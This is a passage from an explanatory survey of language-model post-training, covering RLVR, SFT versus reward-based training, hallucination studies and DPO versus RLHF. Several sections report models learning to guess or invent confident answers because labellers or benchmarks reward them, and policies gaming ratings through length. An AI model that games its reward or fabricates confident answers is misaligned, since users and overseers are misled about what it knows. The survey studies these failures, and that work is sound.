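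They then updated the model only on problems where all eight samples had failed. GRPO learns nothing from such groups, so they gave each failure a reward of −1, which lowers the probability of the wrong answers and leaves more for everything else. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's level on hard benchmarks. A refined version of the idea, which weights problems by how much they could still add to pass@k, gave these results for pass@256:

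| Benchmark | Starting model | Refined method |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 63.3% |

The refined method clearly prevents the loss, and it also raised pass@1 by 2.5 to 12.7 points. The evidence that it adds new abilities is weaker. The only large gain is on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, so ten points is three problems. A model can also fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256, so some problems counted as unsolvable were ones the model could solve, but rarely. Chen and colleagues analyse this sampling noise, but they used a single training set and models of one size.

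Part of the disagreement is over what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises that to 95%, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Training on shorter problems can produce this improvement, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. The model could already do each step some of the time, but a user would reasonably call completing the whole solution a new ability.

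On this evidence, Yue and colleagues are right about what standard recipes did to these models, but their results don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. Training too long on problems a model has already mastered seems to make it fail on problems it used to solve occasionally, and this side effect looks avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes a similar view, and recommends reporting which problems a model lost as well as its final score. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute more of these losses to the usual form of the KL penalty and favour replacing it with another divergence measure.

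None of these experiments used a learned reward, and this matters most for rare responses. A program that checks a final answer is equally reliable for strange and familiar solutions, whereas a reward model's score is least reliable for responses that the starting model almost never writes.

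## Arguments for training on scores instead of demonstrations

A reward model costs money to build and can misjudge unfamiliar text, so developers need a reason to use one instead of collecting more demonstrations. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg gave three arguments in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), and took the most important from a talk by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Three more are common in the research literature.

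Training on scores usually combines a learned reward model, reinforcement learning and the language model's own outputs, but a developer can use each separately. A reward model can pick the best of several samples without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can use a unit test as its reward, with nothing learned from human judgements. A person can correct the language model's drafts and use the corrections for SFT, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Goldberg counts any method with an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, so his case for "RL" covers much more than policy-gradient methods.

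### Many answers are valid

Most prompts have many good responses, and an SFT update lowers the probability of nearly all of them to raise one. Goldberg adds that the demonstration's wording may be hard to learn even when the model could already give an equally good answer in other words. This suggests that training should reward any good answer.

Goldberg himself finds this intuitive but weak, because SFT works well in practice. The mathematics of maximum likelihood explains why. A single update does penalise other good answers, but the loss averages over all the demonstrations. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer "Name a large city in France" with "Paris" and 40 with "Lyon". If the model gives "Paris" probability $p$ and "Lyon" the rest, the average loss is

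$$L(p) = -0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log (1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. At that point each "Paris" demonstration pushes the logit of "Paris" up by 0.4 and each "Lyon" demonstration pushes it down by 0.6. Since 60 × 0.4 equals 40 × 0.6, the pushes cancel and both answers survive. The same happens with any mix of answers, because the average cross-entropy equals a constant plus the KL divergence of the policy from the data.

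Real datasets rarely contain 100 answers to one prompt, and InstructGPT's had only one per prompt. The model therefore has to learn variety from the answers to similar prompts. If explanations for children open in many different ways across the dataset, the model can learn many openings, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. But a model that makes many passes through a small dataset may instead memorise one answer per prompt.

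Reinforcement learning also doesn't clearly fix the loss of variety. A model can earn the same reward by repeating one good answer as by giving many equally good ones, and Kirk and colleagues found that summaries were less varied after RLHF than after SFT.

A better version of the argument is that maximum likelihood, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* points out, doesn't distinguish between making up a fact and picking a different synonym. Suppose a demonstration reads "minor property damage" and the model gives "minor" a probability of 0.3. The loss on that token is 1.20 whether the other 0.7 goes to "slight" or to "major". Other demonstrations will raise the probability of "slight" to the extent that people write it, but the loss has no term for how bad a mistake is. This wouldn't matter if a model fitted human writing perfectly, but real models always have some error left,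 and cross-entropy does little to limit it to harmless mistakes.

This version of the argument supports a score that responds to meaning. In practice that score has to be learned, because ROUGE treats "slight" and "major" alike, but it doesn't require preference data. Goldberg suggests letting the model write its own response and having a second network, trained by supervised learning to compare texts, judge whether it means the same as the human one. The model could then choose its own wording while still being judged against the demonstration.

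### People can judge better than they write

The usual case for learning from comparisons runs as follows:

1. People can often tell which of two responses is better, even if they couldn't have written either.
2. SFT moves the policy towards its demonstrations, including the poor ones.
3. A reward model can extend people's judgements to responses that nobody has rated.
4. Therefore, training on scores can make a policy better than the people who wrote its demonstrations.

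The first premise is stronger than it needs to be. If the quality of a writer's drafts is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average draft scores 0.5 and the better of two drafts averages 0.67. A judge who picks the better draft only three times in four still gets an average of 0.58. Selection therefore beats the average draft whenever the drafts vary and the judge does better than chance. Beating the *best* demonstrators is harder, because the judge has to recognise work that is better than any demonstration.

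OpenAI's summarisation experiment is the best-known evidence for training on scores. The demonstrations were Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. The researchers kept 123,169 posts, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens to reduce the effect of length, and held out about 5%. They asked labellers how faithfully each summary conveyed the post to someone who read only the summary.

In the earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers had approved summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore worked closely with their labellers, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. These labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

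The main test asked labellers to choose between a model's summary and the Reddit user's own:

| Model | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Supervised, about ten times the size of the model below | 43% |
| Human feedback, 1.3 billion parameters | 61% |
| Human feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | about 70% |
| The same, after controlling for length | about 65% |

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a 7 to 45% of the summaries from the larger feedback model, 23% of those written by humans and 20% of those from a supervised model of the same size. The feedback models improved most on coverage, partly because they learned to write longer summaries. Length explains about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models at the larger size.

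So the policy did surpass its demonstrations. But Reddit users wrote those demonstrations casually, while trained and paid labellers did the judging, and the labellers might have written better summaries themselves. The researchers acknowledge that they had no baseline trained on an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. Collecting the comparisons had already taken thousands of labeller hours, and reinforcement learning on the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. The experiment therefore shows that training on careful judgments can produce better summaries than the casually written ones, which is a weaker claim than the first premise. The researchers expected the method to have the greatest advantage where good demonstrations take unusual skill or a lot of time.

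This argument supports a learned reward, because human judgements have to carry over to new responses. The argument doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, since a developer could sample several summaries, keep the one that the reward model scores highest and use it as the next demonstration.

### Scores include negative feedback

Goldberg's second argument comes from learning theory. Demonstrations only show right answers, and a wrong rule can fit all of them. Suppose every demonstration about leap years uses a year such as 1996, 2004 or 2023. A model that learns "every year divisible by four is a leap year" will match them all, then wrongly answer that 1900 was a leap year. A careless teacher can leave that error in place forever by never mentioning 1900. If the model gives its own answers and a truthful teacher grades them, the teacher will mark the error the first time the model is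 asked about 1900.

Goldberg considers this part of the reason for using reinforcement learning, but the theoretical guarantee doesn't fully carry over to RLHF. The theory assumes that the learner picks its own questions, whereas in RLHF the developer supplies the prompts. If none of them involves the year 1900, the error stays hidden, as it did with the demonstrations. The theory also assumes a teacher who knows the truth. A reward model predicts what labellers would prefer, and if none of their comparisons involved 1900, it may have learned the same wrong rule as the policy.

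Supervised training can also use negative feedback. A contrastive loss on preference data, such as the one in direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. A commenter on Goldberg's essay asked why a supervised loss on preferences wouldn't be enough.

However, a fixed dataset can't contain every mistake the policy will make later. Training may remove the errors in the rejected responses while the policy develops others that no pair covers. Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment also favoured the model's own responses, though it measured forgetting rather than errors. The argument therefore supports grading the current model's responses, by any method, more than reinforcement learning or a learned reward.

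### Demonstrations can teach a model to guess

Goldberg gives most weight to an argument about questions that a model has to answer from memory, such as the common causes of flu. He excludes creative writing and tasks where the answer is in the supplied text. The argument is:

1. A pretrained model can recall some facts and not others, and the people writing demonstrations don't know which.
2. When the model can't recall the answer, SFT still trains it to give one. If the model generalises from such examples, it learns to produce specific answers with nothing behind them.
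3. When the policy answers for itself and receives a score, invented answers are usually wrong and score badly.
4. Therefore, truthful answers to such questions require training on scores.

In a talk reported by The Decoder, Schulman compared a pretrained network to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a procedure that reads from it. If a demonstration gives the genre of Star Wars as "sci-fi", the fact is probably already in the graph, so the demonstration trains the model to look things up. If another demonstration correctly names the spin-off film about Han Solo as "Solo" but the graph lacks that fact, the demonstration trains the model to answer without looking anything up.

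Goldberg describes this as teaching the model to "lie", though his argument doesn't assume that the model intends to deceive. He also applies the argument to small models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Because the two models know different facts, the small model learns to make up answers that only ChatGPT knew, and to say "I don't know" about things that ChatGPT didn't know but the small model did.

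Readers of the essay objected that fine-tuning can change every parameter, so training on "Solo" might add the fact to the model, as pretraining would. Goldberg had acknowledged this possibility and called it harmless but not very useful. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of such training. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten sets of worked examples, sampled repeatedly, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

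The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, because the model had learned few of them by then. They did a lot of harm after 50 passes. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy on questions the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. The damage also spread to other kinds of question. For example, fine-tuning on unknown locations can lower accuracy on questions about who founded something. Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model learns a general habit of answering without a basis.

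They also found remedies that keep SFT. Stopping early helps, and so does removing the unknown facts. A third option is to keep those questions but change their answers to "I don't know". In a dataset where half the facts were unknown, this had the following effect at the early stopping point:

| Answer supplied for unknown facts | Test questions answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
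|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 100% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| "I don't know" | 58.7% | 36.3% | 22.4% |

The second model gave somewhat fewer right answers and less than half as many wrong ones. Developers can therefore partly overcome the difficulty described in the first premise by asking a model many times to find out what it knows. This took 170 runs of the model per example. The training was still supervised, but the labels came from grading the model's own answers.

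### Forgetting and guessing are different failures

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, doubt that a habit of guessing explains the lost accuracy. They taught a small Qwen model to match invented places with countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. If SFT taught a general habit of answering without knowledge, training on either kind should have reduced the model's accuracy on real facts by a similar amount.

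With a million invented places, names resembling real ones lowered accuracy on real, previously known facts by 39 points, random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4, and partly random names had an effect in between. With 10,000 places, accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points for four levels of increasing similarity to real names.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each place has a vector $k$ that the network uses to look up its country. Learning a new fact with step size η changes the logit of any given country for an old place by

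$$\eta \times (\text{a term for the two countries}) \times \langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

The last factor measures how similar the two vectors are. "Bergadena" has a vector close to Milan's, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece. A random identifier's vector has little similarity to Milan's, so the effect is weak.

SFT can avoid most of this damage without a reward. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and added a penalty for departing from the copy's predictions, similar to the KL penalty in RLHF. This cut the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Training only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, also protected the known facts, but the model learned almost none of the new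 ones. In training on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with plain SFT, 1.7 with the penalty and 0.9 with attention-only training.

These results are good evidence that a general habit of guessing is not the main cause of *forgetting*. But both groups define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before. Schulman's argument is mainly about questions the model never could answer, where it should admit that it doesn't know.

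Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested those questions directly on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In one multiple-choice dataset, the right answers to familiar questions were spread over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. After SFT, the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions moved towards half B and half C, because it had learned the best blind guess for questions it couldn't answer.

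After SFT on the true answers to trivia questions, the model gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions had "I don't know" as their answer, the model increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions. Attaching the same number of "I don't know" answers to random questions made the model abstain about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. These experiments support the second premise of Goldberg's argument but count against his conclusion, since demonstrations that answered the unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" taught the model when to abstain.

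The InstructGPT results seem to contradict this argument. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%), but the SFT model did so even less often. A reader pointed this out in a comment on Goldberg's essay. Another replied that the figures combine all model sizes, and that the breakdown in the paper's appendix shows SFT ahead only at 175 billion parameters, by a small margin. That would weaken the evidence against the argument, though 175 billion is also the size that mattered most.

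The larger problem is that Ouyang and colleagues, in tasks such as summarisation, counted information as invented if it was missing from the text supplied with the request. Goldberg excluded such tasks, and he expects SFT to handle them well. The figures therefore don't test his argument about memory, though they show that RLHF doesn't reduce every kind of invention.

### When a score rewards guessing

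The third premise, that invented answers score badly, depends on what else the policy could have written. Suppose a right answer earns $a$, a wrong one earns $b$ and "I don't know" earns $c$. If the policy has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worthwhile when

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c-b}{a-b}$$

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
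|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 30% |

Kang and colleagues used PPO to train models with two reward functions that differed only in the reward for abstaining, which was −3 in the first and 0 in the second. A blind guess among four options earned −1.75 on average, so guessing was better than abstaining under the first function and worse under the second. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first function guessed more and the model trained with the second abstained more.

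Most benchmarks use the scoring in the third row, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues. A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" favours a model that always guesses over one that admits uncertainty, so developers who train for high scores will get models that guess. The last row uses the rewards from the French-city example.

These values are harder to set with a learned reward because, as Schulman pointed out in his talk, rankings don't show how much better one answer is than another. Labellers may also lack the information to check a claim, and so approve what sounds right. They will then probably prefer a confident, made-up answer to "I don't know", and the policy will learn to make things up.

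Reward models can also misjudge unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues trained one to predict whether an answer was true, using data in which every unfamiliar example was true. It then gave high scores to unfamiliar claims whether they were true or false. Goldberg attributes this failure to SFT, but here it occurred in the reward model, which was supposed to prevent it.

The researchers also found a way to use this to reduce false statements in biographies and plots of books and films. They first trained a reward model on texts by GPT-3.5, which contained true facts that the smaller Llama 2 could not recognise, and this reward model greatly overrated unfamiliar claims. They trained a second one on texts by Llama 2 itself, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, so it learned to score them low. The policy trained against the second reward model made fewer false statements than either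 the SFT model or the policy trained against the first, and at least as many true ones as the SFT model.

Scores have the clearest advantage over relabelling for long answers. Someone can replace a trivia answer with "I don't know", but it is much harder to rewrite a biography to leave out only the facts that a particular model lacks. A score can penalise the false statements in whatever the policy writes. SFT still has to come first in some cases, because a policy that never writes "I don't know" can't earn a reward for it. Goldberg warns that either method may produce a model that says "I don't know" too often.

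This is a good argument for training that depends on what the model knows, which requires looking at the model's own outputs. A learned reward can provide such training only if it penalises unsupported claims.

### Errors build up in the model's own text

During SFT, the model predicts each token from text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text. An early mistake creates a context unlike the ones the model trained on, which makes further mistakes more likely. Ranzato and colleagues called this problem exposure bias.

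The effect could be large in the worst case, where a model never recovers from its first error. Suppose the model makes an error on 1% of tokens when the text so far is correct. Over a 200-token response, SFT would measure about 2 errors, because each prediction is based on the human text. When the model writes its own responses, 87% of them would contain an error, and on average 114 of the 200 tokens would be at or after the first one. For shorter responses, the number of such tokens grows roughly with the square of the length, from about 2 in a 20-token response to about 7 in a 40-token one.

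Language models do recover from mistakes, so assuming they never do is far too pessimistic. Pretraining text contains typing errors, corrections and changes of mind, and some mistakes, such as a wrong date near the end of an answer, may affect nothing else. But the problem hasn't disappeared, and Schulman listed continuing an earlier mistake among the causes of hallucination.

The OpenAI summarisation researchers gave this mismatch as one reason supervised models write poor text, and expected human feedback to be especially useful for long outputs. Their own summaries were under 48 tokens long, too short to test this. DeepSeekMath's gain from fresh samples is slightly more direct evidence, but exposure bias is only one possible explanation.

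The remedy is to train on text the model has begun. Reinforcement learning does this automatically, but a person could also take a flawed draft from the model, write a good continuation from the point of the error, and add it to the SFT data. This argument therefore supports training on the model's own text, but it is not a reason to prefer a learned reward or even a score.

### Reinforcement learning and changed rules

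In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared how well the two methods carry over to a changed task, using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts images. In the first task, a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In the second task, the model followed walking directions through real city streets, answering with compass directions in training and with "left" and "right" in the test.

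Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. The reward for reinforcement learning came from a program that checked each answer, reported the result and let the model try again. These are the scores under the changed rules, with success rates for the card game and accuracy per step for navigation:

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
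|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The methods also differed when the images changed and the rules stayed the same. Training on New York routes with reinforcement learning raised success on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while training with SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

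The gains in the card game are small, and most of the difference in the table comes from abilities the model lost during SFT. A navigation model trained for long enough on answers such as "northeast" presumably keeps giving them when the prompt asks for "left" or "right". Reinforcement learning also used only one set of rules, so it gave the model no more incentive than SFT did to use the rule in the prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to change the model less, which may explain much of the result, because smaller changes would leave the existing ability to follow instructions intact.

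Chu and colleagues found limits to their claim. Without SFT first, reinforcement learning never improved the model's performance on the card game, because the model rambled and the program couldn't extract an answer to check. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning couldn't restore the model's performance under the changed rules. Much of the benefit also depended on letting the model revise its answers. With the same computation, success under the changed rules improved by 5.99 points when the program could check up to ten attempts, but by only 0.48 when it checked one.

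Later work gives more reason to doubt that SFT only memorises. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalises better but narrows the gap by filtering the SFT data, and notes that small models trained by SFT on a stronger model's responses can match or beat RL at reasoning. Wu and colleagues got much better results from the same mathematics demonstrations by changing only the weight on each token. Chu and colleagues' result seems to apply to long SFT on narrow data, which is common in practice but avoidable.

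A program supplied the reward in this experiment, so the result supports reinforcement learning with a reliable check but can't show that a learned reward would generalise as well. The summarisation work provides some evidence on that question. Its 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, trained only on Reddit posts, was also tested on news articles. Labellers rated its summaries well above those of a model given only SFT on Reddit, and nearly as highly as those of a same-sized model fine-tuned on news summaries, though the feedback model's summaries were about half as long. The reward model also transferred to news, agreeing with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons, while labellers agreed with one another on 66.9%. However, the news-trained model was a weak baseline, because labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summaries it had learned from.

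## Whether a separate reward model and reinforcement learning are needed

Most of the arguments for training on scores do not show that full RLHF is needed. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and fits the policy to preference data with a single classification loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from the RLHF objective, so anyone who accepts that objective needs a reason to prefer training a separate reward model and then using reinforcement learning.

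### Turning the optimal policy into a reward

The derivation starts from the best policy under the KL penalty, which gives each response its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by the total $Z$. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of that policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z$, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $Z$ is the same for both, so it cancels:

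$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The probability of a human choice now depends only on the optimal policy and the reference model. The last step puts the policy being trained in place of the unknown optimum and minimises the negative log-probability of the choices that people made:

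$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward model's loss with the linear head's score replaced by $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, called the implicit reward. It is positive for a response that training has made more probable and negative for one it has made less probable. In the French-city example with β = 0.5, the optimal policy has implicit rewards of 0.14 for "Paris" and "Lyon", −0.56 for "I don't know" and −0.86 for "Berlin". Each is the true reward minus 0.86, which is β log Z, so the differences between implicit rewards equal the differences between true rewards.

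A gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by β times the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong order. Suppose the policy still equals the reference model and a labeller prefers "Lyon" to "Berlin". Both implicit rewards are 0, so with β = 0.5 the weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The logit of "Lyon" rises by 0.25 and that of "Berlin" falls by the same amount. The logits of "Paris" and "I don't know" don't change, whereas a cross-entropy update on "Lyon" would lower the logit of "Paris" by 0.5. As in fitting a reward model, pairs that are already in the right order get less weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

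### The case for fitting preferences directly

DPO takes much less compute than PPO because it uses only the policy and the reference model and generates no responses during training. It can also learn from a good response that the policy would almost never generate. If "Lyon" had started with a probability of 0.001, the update above would still have raised its logit by 0.25, whereas the policy gradient would have barely changed it.

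The substitution doesn't restrict which preferences the policy can express. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every reward function equals some policy's implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Adding that term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or beat it on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

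The statistical comparison is more mixed. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified setting in which rewards and logits are weighted sums of fixed features. With $n$ comparisons, the estimation error scales as $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF and, with a suitable β, as $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ for DPO, where $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of weights in the reward and the policy. If the policy needs four times as many weights as the reward, DPO therefore has about twice the error, or needs four times the data for the same error. But if no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward, RLHF has an error that more data can't remove, while adjusting β can reduce the corresponding error in DPO.

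In this analysis, RLHF has an advantage when the reward is simpler than the policy. But developers usually build a language model's reward model and policy from the same network, with almost the same number of parameters, so it isn't obvious that the advantage applies to language models.

### Why both routes should lead to the same policy

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why methods that train a separate reward model usually produce better policies than methods that don't, even though the extra step can only lose information about human preferences. A reward model fitted to a set of comparisons can't contain more information about those preferences than the comparisons do, because processing data can't add information about their source (the data processing inequality). Sampling new responses from the policy doesn't add any either, because no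 person judges them.

They make the puzzle precise by proving that the two routes are equivalent under certain conditions. In the simplest version there is no reference model, and the score of a response is its log-probability under some policy. Direct fitting then looks for the policy $\hat{\pi}$ that makes the human choices most probable:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)} \log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

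The two-stage route first fits the reward function $\hat{r}$ that makes the same choices most probable. If the candidate reward functions are exactly the log-probabilities of the candidate policies, both fits optimise the same quantity over the same set, so $\hat{r}(x,y) = \log \hat{\pi}(y \mid x)$. Reinforcement learning then maximises the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its responses are. Like the optimum under the KL penalty, the solution is proportional to $e^{\hat{r}}$, which here equals $e^{\log \hat{\pi}} = \hat{\pi}$. Reinforcement learning therefore produces the same policy that direct fitting finds.

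The result holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible responses. It does depend on four assumptions:

- **The reward models and the policies represent the same set of reward functions.** A shared architecture makes this plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because a linear head and a product of token probabilities are different ways to compute a score.
- **Both routes find the exact optimum.** Real training takes a limited number of noisy steps, and reinforcement learning rarely gets close to its theoretical optimum.
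- **People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.** Swamy and colleagues doubt this when the data combine raters who disagree, but the assumption applies equally to both routes.
- **With a reference model, the best of all conceivable policies is one that the network can represent.** This version of the theorem says that RLHF and DPO coincide.

Swamy and colleagues show a related result for training a model to prefer demonstrations to its own samples. With a linear loss, the average update is identical to that of SFT. The model's own samples contribute nothing to this average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average policy gradient unchanged.

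### An experiment where the routes diverge

To find out which assumption fails, Swamy and colleagues made the two methods as similar as they could. They used the Reddit summarisation data and Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model, which added only a linear layer, started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same comparisons.

Both the offline and online versions also used the DPO loss, so a difference between DPO and PPO couldn't explain the result. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy at the start of the run, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst as a new pair. Both used the same hyperparameters and number of gradient steps. The online version sampled only once, so it was online in a weaker sense than PPO, which samples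 continuously.

Online DPO still had a win rate about 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO, as judged by GPT-4o on 600 posts and averaged over three training seeds. The gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of preference data varied. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, even though the reward model had learned from the same comparisons. A second round of offline DPO did not produce the same improvement.

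The extra round of online training also improved a measure that doesn't involve GPT-4o, so any bias GPT-4o has towards the outputs of online training can't explain the whole improvement. This measure combines the likelihood of the preference data with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Direct fitting is supposed to optimise this measure, but the policy trained indirectly scored better on it.

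### Fresh samples, coverage and easier optimisation

Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations, several of them from earlier work. In 2024, Tang and colleagues compared online and offline methods, rejected several other hypotheses and concluded that a policy benefits from feedback on responses it is likely to write. Swamy and colleagues object that this conclusion doesn't explain the mechanism, because the feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old responses. In principle, one could also calculate the best policy for a given reward model without any samples.

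They argue for this objection but ran no separate experiment to test it. It also seems weaker in practice than in principle. Nobody can do the exact calculation for text, and an algorithm working from a limited set of pairs may learn more when those pairs contain the policy's current mistakes.

Another explanation is that offline methods need preference data that cover the possible responses more fully. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that without such data, these methods can't keep the policy close to the reference model. The example of the French cities shows why. If the only comparisons are between "Paris" and "Berlin", the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, relative to the reference model. Probabilities of 0.67 and 0.036 give the same loss as 0.05 and 0.0027, but the second policy has moved about 95% of its probability to answers that appear in no comparison.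 In RLHF, the policy would sample such answers during training, and the KL penalty would discourage them.

Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage explains part of the gap between online and offline methods, but doubt that it explains all of it. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap without closing it, and some offline methods do well without a reference model. In their own experiments, the online and offline versions performed differently even though they used the same form of regularisation.

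Xu and colleagues suggested in 2024 that offline methods face a harder optimisation problem, with more places where training can get stuck. But they compared DPO with PPO, whereas Swamy and colleagues used the same optimiser for their online and offline versions. A subtler possibility is that redundant data can make a solution easier to find, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added prompts from the SFT dataset and used the reward model to label the new samples. This nearly tripled the online training set but barely raised the win rate.

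### Do reward models learn or generalise better?

A reward model doesn't seem to need varied comparisons for online DPO to improve on offline DPO. The best public reward models learn from a wide range of data, so Swamy and colleagues tested whether a reward model benefits from variety more than a policy does. They replaced the human data, which came from many different systems, with pairs sampled only from the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy.

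Another result from the same experiment fits the theory of fresh samples rather well. Online DPO starting from the SFT model had clearly beaten offline DPO with the human data, but now it only matched it. The offline method had caught up once its responses came from the model it was training. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the online method mostly replaces GPT-4o's labels with the reward model's imitation of them. GPT-4o was also the evaluator, which gave the offline method unusually good labels. The experiment changed both the source of the responses and the quality of the labels, so it can't show which change let the offline method catch up.

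The fifth hypothesis is that reward models work better on unfamiliar responses. To examine this, the researchers compared three ways to score responses with the same network: a linear head, the log-probability of the response, and DPO's implicit reward. They tested each on held-out comparisons and then on picking the best of N summaries sampled from the SFT and DPO policies. The linear head did best on the held-out comparisons, followed by the log-probability and then the implicit reward. The three methods ranked in the same order at picking summaries as N grew.

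The separate reward model handles new responses better, but it was already better on familiar ones. Better generalisation to new responses therefore can't be the root explanation, because it doesn't explain the difference on ordinary held-out data.

### A simple judge narrows the search

The explanation Swamy and colleagues favour begins with the generation–verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good response and recognising one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that this gap takes several forms. A computational gap exists when checking a solution takes much less work than finding it, as with Sudoku. A factual gap exists when someone can pick a name from a list but can't recall it. A language model giving a true-or-false verdict chooses among very few tokens, but to write out the answer it has to get a whole sequence right.

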